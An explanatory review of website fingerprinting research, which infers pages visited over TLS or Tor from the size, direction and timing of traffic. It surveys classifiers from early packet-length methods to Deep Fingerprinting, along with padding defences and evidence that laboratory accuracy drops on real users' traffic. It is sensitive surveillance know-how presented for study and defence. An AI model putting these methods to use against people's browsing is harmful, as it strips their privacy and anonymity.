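# Website fingerprinting: what traffic analysis of Tor established, and how far it applies to AI services

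## What encrypted traffic still reveals

Website fingerprinting means inferring which web page a person is visiting from the amount, direction and timing of their encrypted traffic. The observer does not break the encryption or read the content. Goldberg (2020), in *Network-Based Website Fingerprinting*, traces the idea to Wagner and Schneier, who noticed in 1996 that the lengths of encrypted packets reveal something about the data inside. Much of the later work concerns Tor, a network that passes web traffic through a chain of volunteers' computers so that nobody along the way can connect a user with the site they visit. Programs that recognise pages by their traffic do very well in the laboratory, but how well they would do against real users is still disputed, as Shadbeh, Khajavi and Wang (2026) acknowledge in *Reality Check for Tor Website Fingerprinting in the Open World*. The same question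 now arises for AI chat services, which send their answers piece by piece as the model produces them.

### What TLS hides and what it leaves in view

Most websites encrypt their traffic with Transport Layer Security (TLS), the protocol behind the "https" in a web address. *The Transport Layer Security (TLS) Protocol Version 1.3* (Rescorla, 2026) sets out the current standard. A connection begins with a handshake, in which the browser and server agree on secret keys and the server proves its identity. The two sides then split their data into records and encrypt each one separately. Someone who intercepts the traffic cannot read the records, and cannot change one without the receiver detecting it.

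TLS does not hide the length of the data it carries, as Rescorla states, and an outsider can also see each packet's timing and direction. An application can add padding, which is filler inside the encryption, so that an outsider sees only the combined length. It can also send records that contain only filler to cover a silence. TLS supports both methods but leaves the decision to the application's developer. A drawback is that robust protection of this kind would probably slow connections by delaying packets and adding more of them.

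Every packet also carries the numerical address of its destination server, since the network could not deliver it otherwise. Before connecting, the browser has usually looked up the site's name in the Domain Name System (DNS), the internet's directory, traditionally with an unencrypted query. The first message of the TLS handshake then normally contains the site's name in plain text. *TLS Encrypted Client Hello* (Rescorla, Oku and colleagues, 2026) specifies an extension that encrypts this name. Rescorla and colleagues caution that a plain DNS query or the server's address may still identify the site. Encrypted DNS hides the query, and an address is a weak clue where many sites share one server.

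An internet provider watching an ordinary HTTPS connection can therefore usually tell which site is being visited without fingerprinting. It needs fingerprinting to identify the particular page, which on a medical or legal site may be the sensitive part. Where encryption also hides the site names and many sites share one IP address, the provider is left mostly with the pattern of traffic. Goldberg's list of what remains visible includes the size and timing of DNS lookups, the size and timing of the page's own traffic, and the extra connections a browser opens to load scripts and other parts of a page.

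### Tor's three relays

A virtual private network (VPN) sends all of a user's traffic through one company's server, which hides the destination from the internet provider. But Cui, Wang and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Comprehensive Survey of Website Fingerprinting Attacks and Defenses in Tor* that the VPN company can then see both who the user is and what they do online.

Tor divides that knowledge among relays. The Tor Project, which develops Tor, outlines the design in *A short introduction to Tor*. The user's software chooses a path, or circuit, of usually three relays: a guard, a middle relay and an exit. It agrees on a separate key with each relay and wraps the data in one layer of encryption per relay. Each relay removes its own layer and passes on the rest, and has only the addresses of its two neighbours. The guard therefore has the user's address but not the destination. The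 exit contacts the destination, but the only other address it has is the middle relay's.

Data travels along the circuit in cells of equal size, and the sender pads any cell it cannot fill. Research papers generally give the size as 512 bytes, which was once exact. The Tor Project's code documentation page *Constant CELL_DATA_LEN* now gives it as 514 bytes, of which 509 carry data. On an ordinary TLS connection, a short request and part of a photograph produce packets of different lengths, but on Tor both travel in cells of the same size. Goldberg gives this as one of two reasons why successful fingerprinting of Tor came later than fingerprinting of plain TLS. The other is that Tor picks relays at random, so the same page arrives at a different pace from one circuit to the next.

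Making cells equal in size does not hide their number, direction or timing. Anyone between the user and the middle relay can record this information, whether they run the local network, the internet provider or the guard relay. These observers know the user's address but not the destination, which website fingerprinting tries to infer.

These observers see slightly different things. The provider sees a single encrypted connection between user and guard, with the cells packed into TLS records and the records split into network packets. If the user loads two pages at once, their traffic is mixed together. A guard operator sees the individual cells, each with a number that identifies its circuit. Tor Browser, which most people use with Tor, opens a separate circuit for each site in the address bar. Shadbeh and colleagues observe that a guard operator can therefore separate simultaneous page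 loads by sorting on the circuit number. The operator can also observe the same user for a long time, because a user's software typically keeps the same guards for months.

The Tor Project's *Tor Guard Specification* gives the arithmetic behind keeping the same few entry relays, called guards. Suppose an attacker runs k of the network's N relays, and users pick a new entry and exit for every circuit. The attacker would control both ends of a fraction F = (k/N)² of all circuits. After a user has built C circuits, the probability that the attacker has controlled both ends of at least one is 1 − (1 − F)^C. With 5% of the relays, F is only 0.25%, but after a thousand circuits the probability is about 92%. If users keep a few guards instead, those whose guards aren't run by the attacker avoid this risk, but those who pick one of the attacker's relays are exposed for a long time.

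An attacker who can observe both ends of a Tor connection can match the volume and timing of the traffic entering Tor with the traffic leaving it. According to the Tor Project's *How Tor uses entry guards to protect users from correlation attacks*, no practical network as fast as Tor is known to prevent this reliably. Website fingerprinting requires observing only the user's end. Browser fingerprinting is a separate technique, in which a website recognises a returning visitor by the peculiarities of their browser and device.

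### Why two page loads look different

A browser fetches a page in pieces. It requests the main document first, then the images, stylesheets and scripts that the document names. Scripts may request more files when they run. As an example, two hypothetical pages might each total 90 kilobytes, with each cell carrying about 500 bytes of page data and each request taking one cell.

| Stage of loading | News article | Page with a small map |
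|---|---|---|
| First | 1 request, 40 cells back (the text) | 1 request, 10 cells back (a short document) |
| Second | 2 requests, 140 cells back (a stylesheet and a photograph) | 1 request, 50 cells back (a script) |
| Third | none | 12 requests, 120 cells back (the tiles of the map) |
| Total | 3 cells out, 180 in | 14 cells out, 180 in |

An observer can tell the two pages apart by how the data is arranged, even though the user receives the same total amount from each. The article arrives in two runs of cells, the second much longer than the first. The map page arrives in three, with a pause while the script starts up and then a dozen requests in quick succession. Researchers call an unbroken run of cells in one direction a burst. Cui and colleagues consider bursts among the most informative features of a trace because they stay fairly stable from one visit to the next.

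A trace is the recorded sequence of packets or cells for one page load. Cui and colleagues write it as w = [(t₁, d₁), (t₂, d₂), …, (t_N, d_N)], where N is the number of packets or cells, t is the time each one passes, and d is +1 if it leaves the user and −1 if it arrives. Without the times, the news article's trace is one +1, forty −1s, two +1s and a hundred and forty −1s.

Real traces are messier, and two loads of the same page almost never produce the same one. Tor's flow control makes the receiving side send an acknowledgement for every 50 cells of a stream and another for every 100 cells of a circuit, so some outgoing cells are not requests. Advertisements also change between visits, and a relay may be busy or the web server slow. An observer therefore has to judge how closely a trace resembles those of known pages instead of looking for an exact match.

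### Learning to recognise a page

Researchers make that judgement with supervised classification, a branch of machine learning in which a program learns categories from labelled examples. To make the examples, the observer loads known pages and labels each trace with its page. A training procedure then adjusts a function f until f(w), its output for a trace w, matches the label as often as possible. Given a trace from somebody else's connection, the trained function, or classifier, returns the page that fits best, which may not be the page that was loaded.

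Older classifiers used measurements that people had chosen by hand, such as the number of cells in each direction or the lengths of bursts. The first one aimed at Tor, by Herrmann and colleagues in 2009, was of this type and had limited accuracy. Newer classifiers are mostly neural networks, which find useful patterns in the raw sequence without anyone specifying them. They perform much better on test data but still depend on their training examples. If real users' traffic differs from the training traffic, because they have a slower connection or several tabs open, or because the page has changed since, the patterns the classifier learned may no longer apply.

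### Closed worlds, open worlds and four kinds of outcome

Monitored pages are the pages that an observer has trained the classifier to recognise. In a closed-world test, users visit only monitored pages, so the classifier just has to pick one from the list. The usual score is accuracy, the share of traces it labels correctly. Closed-world tests are convenient for comparing methods, but they represent real surveillance poorly because the observer would have to monitor every page the user might open, which Goldberg calls impractical.

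In an open-world test, users can visit pages that were not in the classifier's training data. The classifier therefore also needs an output for "none of the monitored pages". It can miss a visit to a monitored page or wrongly flag a visit to an unmonitored one. In an invented example, 100 of 10,000 visits are to monitored pages.

| | Alarm | No alarm | All visits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitored page | 90 | 10 | 100 |
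| Any other page | 99 | 9,801 | 9,900 |
| Total | 189 | 9,811 | 10,000 |

Recall is the share of monitored visits that the classifier correctly identifies, here 90 out of 100, or 90%. The false-positive rate is the share of other visits that it wrongly flags, here 99 out of 9,900, or 1%. Precision is the share of alarms that are correct, here 90 out of 189, or a little under 48%. Many papers also give the F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which is 0.62 here. These counts group all the monitored pages together, so they don't show whether the classifier mistakes one monitored page for another.

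Overall accuracy is nearly useless as a measure here, because a program that never raised an alarm would classify 99% of visits correctly, slightly more than the classifier's 98.9%.

The base rate is the share of all visits that the observer is looking for, 1% in this example. Recall and the false-positive rate do not depend on it directly, because each is a proportion within one row of the table, but precision does, because it combines both rows. If the 10,000 visits included 1,000 monitored ones, the same recall and false-positive rate would produce 900 correct alarms and 90 false ones, raising precision to 91%. A precision figure therefore means little without the base rate. Some researchers report r-precision, which fixes the number of unmonitored visits for every monitored one.

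Most classifiers also have an adjustable threshold for how close a match must be before they raise an alarm. A stricter threshold gives fewer false alarms but more missed visits, so papers often plot precision against recall to show the range of results one classifier can produce.

This arithmetic does not determine what base rate a researcher should assume. Perry (2023) warns in *A New Threat Model for the Tor Protocol* that even papers with a full set of metrics can get the base rate wrong by underestimating how much activity the observer would have to search through, and that this mistake is particularly common in work on passive traffic analysis.

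## The case that website fingerprinting is a practical threat

Researchers who consider website fingerprinting a practical threat argue largely from its track record. In the early 2000s, classifiers could tell a handful of pages apart on simple encrypted connections. By 2018, they could recognise nearly every page in a test set of about a hundred on Tor, and several protections that had worked against one generation of classifiers had failed against the next. Newer methods have since replaced most of these classifiers, so accuracy figures from before 2025 are out of date, but the argument depends on the rise in accuracy over time.

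### From file sizes to packet lengths

*Analysis of the SSL 3.0 protocol* (Wagner and Schneier, 1997), a security review of the forerunner of TLS, briefly described the problem and credited the observation to a colleague, Bennet Yee. An eavesdropper could work out which server a browser had contacted and the lengths of the web address it requested and the page it received. Search engines could already catalogue a server's public pages by length, so the two lengths would often be enough to identify the page. Wagner and Schneier recommended that SSL support random-length padding with every type of cipher.

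Cheng and Avnur built the first implementation of website fingerprinting in 1998, according to *Website Fingerprinting at Internet Scale* (Panchenko, Lanze and colleagues, 2016). It compared file sizes on a server that the observer already knew. Volunteers in a laboratory browsed a site for five to ten minutes, pausing for two seconds between pages, and the program identified 88 of the 92 pages they opened, according to *k-fingerprinting* (Hayes and Danezis, 2015). The whole page set contained 489 pages, according to a table of earlier results in *I Know Why You Went to the Clinic* (Miller and colleagues, 2014).

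*Fingerprinting Websites Using Traffic Analysis* (Hintz, 2003) examined a harder case, SafeWeb, a proxy service that fetched pages for users and so hid the destination server from eavesdroppers. Hintz identified every page, but the test had only five. *Statistical Identification of Encrypted Web Browsing Traffic* (Sun, Simon and colleagues, 2002) worked on a far larger scale, using the number and sizes of the files that make up a page. According to Miller and colleagues' table, the method detected 75% of visits to 2,000 monitored pages in a set of 100,000, with a false-positive rate of 1.5%.

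All these methods relied on early browsers opening a separate connection for each file, which exposed the file's size. Later browsers sent many files over one connection. Bissias, Liberatore and colleagues (2005), in *Privacy Vulnerabilities in Encrypted HTTP Streams*, therefore used the sizes and timing of individual packets. Their method was only 23% accurate on 100 sites.

A year later, Liberatore and Levine (2006), in *Inferring the Source of Encrypted HTTP Connections*, did much better with less information. They chose the 2,000 sites that people in their university department visited most, and loaded each front page four times a day for two months through an encrypted tunnel to a single proxy. They ignored timing and kept only the length and direction of each packet. One of their two classifiers compared the set X of packet lengths in a new trace with the set Y recorded for a known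 site:

S(X, Y) = |X ∩ Y| / |X ∪ Y|

One classifier measured the similarity of two sets of packet lengths by dividing the number of lengths that appear in both by the number that appear in either. With 1,000 sites and a day's worth of training data, it named the right site 72% of the time. A second classifier, which also counted how often each length occurred, was right 68% of the time. With ten guesses allowed, the figures rose to 89% and 86%.

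Liberatore and Levine also found that accuracy fell from 73% to 63% when four weeks separated training from testing. It hardly changed when they collected the training data after the test traffic instead of before, so an investigator could record someone's connection first and build the library of known sites later.

They thought the set-comparison classifier would scale to the whole internet, which then had about 38 million active sites. Its accuracy followed the line 1.068 − 0.034 log₂N, where N is the number of sites, so each doubling lowered accuracy by about 3.4 percentage points. At 38 million sites, the formula gives an accuracy of roughly 21%. That would be very high for so many candidates, but it extends a line fitted to at most 2,000 front pages by a factor of 19,000.

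Padding every packet to the maximum length reduced the two classifiers' accuracy to 0.1% and 7.7%, but it required sending about two and a half times as much data. Tor already sent its data in equal-sized cells. Liberatore and Levine suspected this would not be enough to prevent fingerprinting, because an observer might still work out the underlying sizes by grouping packets that arrived close together.

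### How Tor lost its apparent immunity

Early evidence suggested that Tor resisted website fingerprinting. In 2009 Herrmann and colleagues tried to recognise 775 home pages by counting how often each packet length occurred. They identified more than 90% of pages on encrypted connections through a single intermediary, but only 3% on Tor. *Deep Fingerprinting* (Sirinam and Juarez, 2018) attributes the low figure to the choice of measurement, since packet lengths barely distinguish pages when every cell is the same size. Even so, 3% was more than twenty times the success rate of random guessing.

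Two years later, Panchenko and colleagues tested the same set of pages using other features, including the total volume of traffic in each direction, the load time and the number of bursts. Accuracy rose to about 55%. The earlier 3% figure was due to a weak classifier, though people had taken it as evidence that Tor was strong.

The 2011 study also included the first open-world test. According to the Tor Project's *A Critique of Website Traffic Fingerprinting Attacks*, the test used a handful of censored pages and subsets of 5,000 pages from a pool of a million. The classifier recognised up to 73% of visits to the monitored pages.

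The Tor Project responded with an experimental version of Tor Browser that varied the order of requests and the number it sent at once. Panchenko and colleagues report that two later studies found this defense less effective than its designers had assumed, and that on small sets of pages it might even make recognition easier.

One of those studies, by Cai and colleagues in 2012, compared whole traces by edit distance, the number of insertions, deletions and swaps needed to turn one sequence into another. It recognised more than 80% of page loads when there were 100 possible pages, and more than 70% when there were 800. Wang and Goldberg refined the comparison in 2013 and recognised more than 90% with 100 pages. Both methods needed so much computation that Sirinam and Juarez consider them impractical.

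In 2014, Wang and colleagues introduced a classifier that needed much less computation than earlier attacks. Called k-NN (k-nearest neighbours), it finds the k training traces most similar to a new one and uses their labels to classify it. It compares traces on almost 4,000 measurements and learns how much weight to give each. It was 91% accurate at telling 100 pages apart. In an open-world test with 5,000 other pages, it detected about 85% of visits to monitored pages, with a false-positive rate of 0.6%. The monitored pages came from lists of sites blocked in China, Saudi Arabia and the United Kingdom, which made the test more like the task a censor would face.

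### Two verdicts on a hundred thousand pages

Two new classifiers appeared at almost the same time, and both matched k-NN on a hundred pages. Tests of each on a far larger set of pages led to nearly opposite conclusions.

CUMUL, by Panchenko and colleagues, turns a trace into a curve that rises by the size of each arriving packet and falls by the size of each departing one. For the hypothetical news article described earlier, the curve drops by one cell, climbs by 40, drops by two and climbs by 140. The classifier uses the curve's height at 100 evenly spaced points, along with four simple totals. On 100 pages, its accuracy was 91% to 92%, and it was almost the same whether the data consisted of Tor cells, TLS records or ordinary network packets. This suggests that an internet provider could do about as well as a guard operator, at least when the user loads one page at a time.

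Panchenko and colleagues then asked whether an observer could find a particular page among everything people read on the web. They collected pages from links on Twitter, search results and links on popular sites, and chose 1,125 at random as targets. They used a separate classifier for each target, and called a page reliably detectable if its classifier caught more than 90% of visits to it. With 1,000 background pages, 60% of the targets were reliably detectable, but fewer than 5% were with 111,884.

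The conditions favoured the observer, who could train on 90% of the background pages and did not have to distinguish a target page from other pages on the same site. When Panchenko and colleagues limited training to 5,000 background pages and tested against 100,000, the classifiers confused each of 1,000 target pages with at least eight others. Panchenko and colleagues concluded that the method cannot reliably prove that someone visited a page, though it might narrow a list of suspects.

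In a small closed world of 20 sites, recognising a whole website from a sample of its pages was harder than recognising home pages, with an accuracy of 82% against 99%. But as the background grew, precision for whole websites levelled off at a high value instead of continuing to fall. An observer who only wants to know whether someone reads a certain news site therefore has a better chance than one looking for a particular page.

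Hayes and Danezis were much more confident about k-fingerprinting. Their program trains a random forest, which is a large collection of decision trees. Each tree uses a series of yes-or-no tests to sort a trace into one of many groups, and the list of those groups across all the trees is the trace's fingerprint. In the open-world version, the program reports a visit to a monitored page only if the k most similar training fingerprints all belong to that page.

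Hayes and Danezis also report 91% accuracy on 100 pages. With 5,000 unmonitored pages, they report 88% recall and a false-positive rate of 0.5%. They then monitored 55 of the most popular home pages against 100,000 unmonitored pages. After training on 16,000 of the unmonitored pages, they had 91% recall and a false-positive rate of 0.3%. About one test visit in fifty was to a monitored page, and 86% of alarms were correct.

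The program did even better with onion services, which Hayes and Danezis call by their older name, hidden services. These sites are reachable only through Tor, which hides the server's location as well as the user's. When the program monitored 30 of them, it achieved 81% recall. It raised false alarms for only 16 of 84,000 ordinary pages because onion services look unlike the rest of the web.

Much of the disagreement is over which pages are realistic. Hayes and Danezis used the home pages of popular sites, and argued that links trending on social media are too short-lived to show how well the method works in general. Panchenko and colleagues argued, against the earlier literature as a whole, that people mostly read articles, profiles and other inner pages, so home pages make poor background traffic. The target pages also differed. Popular home pages may be unusually distinctive, while a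 random page from a large site closely resembles many others.

The two results can therefore both be right. Hayes and Danezis found that error rates vary widely between pages, and that an observer can measure these rates in advance and monitor only the pages that are easy to identify. This helps an observer who is free to choose which pages to monitor, but not one who needs to detect a particular page that resembles others.

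### Deep Fingerprinting

Researchers then moved from hand-picked measurements to deep learning, which uses neural networks with many layers. Rimmer and colleagues trained such a network on 2,500 traces per site and reached 96.3% accuracy, but did not outperform CUMUL. Sirinam and Juarez designed a deeper network, Deep Fingerprinting, which became the standard comparison for later work.

Deep Fingerprinting is a convolutional neural network, a design borrowed from image recognition. Its early layers slide small filters along the trace, and each filter responds to one short pattern wherever it occurs. Later layers combine short patterns into longer ones, and the last layers predict the site. The input is the sequence of cell directions, +1 or −1, for up to 5,000 cells, without times or sizes.

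For the closed-world test, an automated Tor Browser on ten university machines loaded the home pages of the 100 most popular sites 1,250 times each. After removing failed loads, Sirinam and Juarez had 95 sites with 1,000 traces each. Deep Fingerprinting labelled 98.3% of test traces correctly, the highest accuracy anyone had reported for Tor.

The improvement on ordinary Tor traffic was small, however. CUMUL scored 97.3% on the same traces, and with only 50 traces per site both scored about 90%. Most of the older classifiers did two to four percentage points better than in their original papers because they had more training data. Some of the progress between 2014 and 2018 therefore came from larger data sets rather than better methods.

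The difference was much bigger on traffic protected by a defence. Sirinam and Juarez retrained every classifier on the protected traffic, which assumes the observer knows which defence is in use.

| Defence | Extra data | Extra delay | Deep Fingerprinting | CUMUL | k-fingerprinting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 98.3% | 97.3% | 95.5% |
| WTF-PAD (fills telltale gaps with dummy packets) | 64% | 0% | 90.7% | 60.3% | 69.0% |
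| Walkie-Talkie (makes pairs of pages look alike) | 31% | 34% | 49.7% | 38.4% | 7.0% |
| BuFLO (sends at a constant rate) | 246% | 137% | 12.6% | 13.5% | 13.1% |
| Tamaraw (sends at a constant rate in each direction) | 328% | 242% | 11.8% | 16.8% | 11.0% |

The result for WTF-PAD mattered most, because Tor's developers had said they preferred this kind of padding. Earlier tests had suggested it worked. For example, Hayes and Danezis had measured only 30% accuracy for k-fingerprinting against their own version of the padding. Sirinam and Juarez think the padding failed because it disturbs some parts of a trace at random and leaves others nearly intact, and a convolutional network can recognise an intact part wherever it appears. They informed the Tor Project, which expressed concern about the defence.

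Walkie-Talkie did better because it makes pairs of pages look the same, so no classifier can be right more than about half the time. But the correct page was among Deep Fingerprinting's top two guesses in 98% of cases, so an observer with some other clue, such as the user's language, could often choose between them. Deep Fingerprinting did no better than earlier classifiers against the two constant-rate defences. Sirinam and Juarez consider the overhead of both defences too high for Tor.

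The open-world test added 20,000 sites that were absent from the classifier's training data. Deep Fingerprinting reached a precision of 0.99 and a recall of 0.94 on unprotected traffic, and a precision of 0.96 and a recall of 0.68 on traffic protected by the WTF-PAD defense. Almost a third of the test visits were to monitored sites, far more than most observers could expect. At one setting, the classifier had a recall of 95.7% and a false-positive rate of 0.7%. If only 1% of visits were to monitored sites, precision at those rates would be about 58%.

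### Timing, fewer examples and earlier guesses

Researchers next worked on the gaps and weaknesses in Deep Fingerprinting. Deng, Zhao and colleagues (2026) summarise the main lines of this work in *SCSM*.

Tik-Tok uses the timing of packets as well as their direction. Researchers had long disagreed about whether this was worthwhile. Hayes and Danezis found that the gaps between packets improved accuracy only slightly, and that simple counts, especially the number of incoming packets, were the most informative. Liberatore and Levine left timing out because training data that includes it may be valid only for the place where the observer collected it. But Cui and colleagues point out that timing is hard to hide, since it depends on the server, the network and the user, and defences that disguise it often slow pages down. More recently, Shadbeh and colleagues found that classifiers that ignore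 timing perform much better when network conditions change, which supports Liberatore and Levine's caution.

Triplet Fingerprinting addresses the need for training data. Bhat (2018), which presents a rival network, Var-CNN, notes that with little data Deep Fingerprinting did about as well as CUMUL, and that traces can change within hours or days. An observer may therefore not have time to collect a thousand fresh examples of each page. Triplet Fingerprinting trains on groups of three traces, two from the same site and one from another, and learns to place the matching two close together and the third far away. After this training, it needs only a few examples of each new site.

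Robust Fingerprinting, from 2023, divides a page load into short time slots and counts the packets going each way in every slot. A few extra or delayed packets alter the exact sequence but barely affect the counts. In Shadbeh and colleagues' comparison, Robust Fingerprinting held up better than Deep Fingerprinting when pages had changed since training or when the observer saw only part of the traffic. Holmes, from 2024, tries to identify a site before the page has finished loading, which would help a censor who wants to cut the connection.

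All of these programs lose accuracy when real traffic differs from the training traffic, and the newest programs try to reduce that loss. Deng and colleagues train their program, SCSM, in two stages, much as developers train language models. SCSM first learns from unlabelled traces. It cuts them into fragments, recombines the same group of traces in two different ways and learns to recognise that the two versions belong together. The researchers then use a small number of labelled traces to adapt it to the sites of interest. On traffic from later weeks than the training traffic, SCSM had the right site among its first three guesses 16.4% more often than the best competing method. Another recent program, TraVerse, adapts an existing language model to read traffic as if it were text.

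These methods have replaced Deep Fingerprinting at the forefront of research, but the older network still performs well. In 2026, Shadbeh and colleagues tested classifiers against background traffic from real Tor users, and Deep Fingerprinting did best, with a precision of 0.956 and a recall of 0.922 when 9% of visits were to monitored pages.

### What the history is supposed to prove

Sirinam and Juarez end their paper by calling for stronger defences because "attacks only get better". Published attacks stay available, so an observer can always use the best one so far, and a defence has to withstand classifiers that nobody has invented yet. WTF-PAD, for example, failed against a later classifier. Traffic recorded years ago is also exposed to later methods, provided the observer still has, or can recreate, examples of the pages as they were. Liberatore and Levine succeeded with training data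 collected after the traffic, which shows that examples can be recreated after a gap of a few weeks.

The rise from 3% to 98% exaggerates the improvement, though, because the first figure is for 775 pages and the last for 95, and classification is easier with fewer pages to choose from. The best evidence of progress is the jump from 3% to 55% on the same 775 pages, which came from abandoning a measurement that could not work on Tor. Since then, the clearest gains have been against low-overhead defences and in reducing the training data required.

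A local eavesdropper can carry out website fingerprinting, and Panchenko and colleagues call this one of the weakest adversaries that Tor is meant to resist. The eavesdropper needs access to only one link near the user, and the equipment is modest. Deep Fingerprinting took about an hour to train on an ordinary graphics card. Because the eavesdropper copies traffic without delaying or altering it, neither the user nor Tor can detect the attack. The lack of known victims is therefore weak evidence about whether anyone is doing this.

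Real observers may also have information that a laboratory classifier lacks. Sirinam and Juarez give the example of a user who reads only one or two languages. An observer who knew this could rule out most of the web and dismiss many false alarms.

The pages that most need protection may be the easiest to recognise. Advice on an illness or instructions for contacting a lawyer can stay the same for months, whereas a news site changes hourly. Liberatore and Levine expected that pages with fixed content would seldom need fresh training data. Some sensitive pages can also be identified on ordinary HTTPS connections. The internet provider usually knows the site already, and Miller and colleagues identified the individual page with 90% accuracy in a set of 6,388.

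It is less certain how long a trained classifier stays useful for such pages. Liberatore and Levine's classifier lost ten points of accuracy in four weeks on the sites their colleagues visited. Panchenko and colleagues report that Juarez and others, working on Tor, measured a 40% drop in accuracy in less than ten days for the 100 most popular home pages, and almost total failure after 90 days. Popular home pages probably change faster than a clinic's advice page, but neither study measured sensitive pages separately.

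## The case that laboratory accuracy overstates the threat

Sceptics accept the high accuracy figures but doubt that they apply to real Tor users. Researchers have themselves generated nearly all the traffic they study, usually with an automated browser that loads a short list of popular pages. They have trained and tested their classifiers on traffic from the same source. The objection began in 2013 as a statistical argument, and researchers have since tested it, first on altered laboratory traffic and later on traffic from real users.

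### Perry's critique

In a post on the Tor Project's blog, Mike Perry considered three goals an attacker might have: blocking certain pages without blocking the rest of Tor, finding everyone who visits a few chosen pages, and recognising every page that anyone opens. He thought the published tests were too small to show that any of these was feasible.

Much of the argument concerned the size of the web. A classifier tells pages apart by a limited number of measurements. As the number of pages grows, more of them look alike on those measurements, so the classifier must miss more visits or raise more false alarms. Perry thought every attack paper since Panchenko and colleagues' 2011 study had used too few pages to show this effect. The papers also reported recognising websites when their classifiers had recognised only single pages. They left out pages behind a login and all non-web traffic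 on Tor, although a Twitter search left open in a tab might produce much the same pattern as a chat program.

One page can also produce at least eight traffic patterns by Perry's count, depending on whether the browser has already cached parts of it, whether scripts are on and whether the user blocks advertisements. Tao Wang, whose work Perry had criticized, replied in the comments that Tor Browser gives everyone the same settings for scripts and advertisements and keeps no cache on disk. Most of that variation therefore disappears the first time someone opens a page after starting the browser.

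Wang also saw no reason for the false-positive rate to rise with the number of pages, since a larger web contains more pages that the classifier correctly rejects as well as more that it wrongly flags. Later evidence partly supports Perry, because the number of pages that Panchenko and colleagues' 2016 classifiers could reliably detect fell sharply as the set of background pages grew.

Perry also warned that a low base rate would make most alarms false, and that the same false alarms would recur. If two pages produce similar traffic, the classifier will confuse them on every visit, so watching a user for longer does not clear that user of suspicion.

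Perry concluded from these arguments that fairly simple defences would keep the attack impractical. The critique gave good reasons to distrust claims that every defence had failed, but it did not measure how much accuracy an attacker would lose in realistic conditions.

### Breaking the assumptions one at a time

Juarez, Afroz and colleagues made such measurements in *A Critical Evaluation of Website Fingerprinting Attacks* (2014). Juarez later helped to develop Deep Fingerprinting, so the critics and the developers of attacks overlap. The paper lists the assumptions behind earlier attacks, including that the user opens one page at a time and runs nothing else over Tor. Earlier work also assumed that the attacker can reproduce the user's browser version and network connection, and can tell where in the traffic each page load begins and ends.

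The researchers loaded the home pages of the 100 most popular sites under one set of conditions and trained a classifier on the results. They tested it on more page loads under the same conditions, and then on loads with one condition changed. Their main figures come from a faster, less accurate version of Wang and Goldberg's 2013 classifier, but the other classifiers they tried lost accuracy similarly.

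| What changed between training and testing | Accuracy with no change | Accuracy after the change |
|---|---|---|
| A second page started loading half a second after the first | 77% | 10% |
| Tor Browser 3.5 to the older 2.4.7 | 76% | 16% |
| Tor Browser 3.5 to the slightly newer 3.5.2.1 | 76% | 72% |
| A university network in Leuven to a data centre in New York | 67% | 9% |
| A data centre in Singapore to a data centre in New York | 76% | 69% |

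The two-page test was lenient because it counted naming either page as a success. When Juarez and colleagues counted only the page in the foreground, the scores fell by about half. Delaying the second page by five seconds did not raise the scores, even though it left about 30% of the first page's traffic free of overlap.

Although Singapore and New York are far apart, a classifier trained on traffic from one worked nearly as well on traffic from the other, so distance does not explain the differences in results between locations. Both machines belonged to the same hosting company, while the Leuven machine had a different kind of connection. The classifier had apparently learned features of the connection as well as the page, which is a problem for an attacker who trains in a data centre and watches people at home.

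The same study found that accuracy dropped rapidly as training data aged, as described earlier. Some of the page changes behind this drop were trivial. Over three days in February, loads of Google's German home page fell into two groups by size, because Google had replaced its logo with a Valentine's Day drawing on some of them. A Tor user may also get a site in a different language depending on the exit relay's location, and the English version of ask.com sent about five times as much data as the German one.

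Juarez and colleagues also studied which pages people actually open, using the browsing records of 80 people whom other researchers had paid to do writing tasks on supplied computers. Only about 5% of the addresses were home pages of the 100 most popular sites, while half were other pages on those sites. The team loaded 100 addresses from each of three people and used a classifier trained on popular home pages to identify the sites. It was right 97 times out of 1,200. Many of the failures were inevitable because the classifier could not answer "none of these". But even among the 824 loads from sites on the popularity list, it was right only about 12% of the time.

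The researchers did not test the assumption that an attacker can tell where a page load begins and ends, but they cited earlier work that found this very hard on real network traffic. This difficulty mainly affects an internet provider, since a guard operator can sort traffic by circuit.

These losses in accuracy all occur when the attacker's training traffic was collected under different conditions from the victim's. An attacker could reduce them by collecting traffic with several tabs open, on several networks and with each browser version in use, and repeating this every few days. The experiments therefore show that the attack takes more work than the early papers implied, but they do not set a limit on its accuracy. The mismatch between browser versions was also worse in 2014 because Tor Browser did not yet update itself.

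Deng, Chen and colleagues (2025) note in *Beyond a Single Perspective* that recent methods exceed 90% accuracy in controlled experiments, but that most studies still test a single scenario.

### Training on real users' traffic

A guard operator can record real users' traffic but cannot tell which site each trace belongs to. Without those labels, nobody can train a classifier on the traffic or check its predictions. In *Online Website Fingerprinting*, Cherubin, Jansen and Troncoso (2022) avoided this problem by collecting data at the exit relay. The exit looks up each site's name, so its operator can label the trace with the site, though not with the page or the user. Anyone may run an exit relay. Because Tor picks a new exit for every circuit, one relay eventually carries a broad sample of real Tor traffic, including the effects of multiple open tabs, different browser versions and recent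 changes to pages. An attacker could train a classifier there and use it on traffic recorded near the user.

To study this without exposing anyone, the researchers used a version of Triplet Fingerprinting that stored only an average for each site. Triplet Fingerprinting needs few examples and had reached 85% accuracy in an earlier test with training and test data collected years apart on different networks. When a trace arrived, the program predicted the site, checked the prediction against the real label, updated that site's average and discarded the trace. This let it keep up with page changes without building an archive of anyone's traffic.

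Other precautions protected the sites' names and the users' identities. The software replaced each name with a code, and the researchers later destroyed the key that linked codes to names. At the guard relay, they classified only page loads from their own automated browser, which identified itself with a signal. The Tor Research Safety Board reviewed the plan and considered the remaining risk small. At the end, the researchers destroyed the trained classifiers, so nobody can repeat their analysis on the same data.

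In the main test, the exit relay carried 3.9 million traces from 671,149 sites over a week in July 2020. The monitored sites came from the 100 that users had visited most through that relay. Accuracy was above 95% with five monitored sites, but fell below 80% with 25 and below 60% with 100.

Even the figure for five sites flatters the attack, because almost all visits were unmonitored and overall accuracy means little in that case.

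Results also varied widely between sites. Of the 95 popular sites that appeared during the test, the classifier missed fewer than a quarter of the visits to 45, but more than nine in ten of the visits to another six. It did much worse on a second list, drawn from all levels of popularity. Of the 307 sites from that list that appeared, it missed more than three-quarters of the visits to 262. Average accuracy on this list was still about 60%, mainly because the classifier almost always recognised one site with more than 15,000 visits. Cherubin and colleagues suspect that those visits came from copies of Tor Browser checking for updates.

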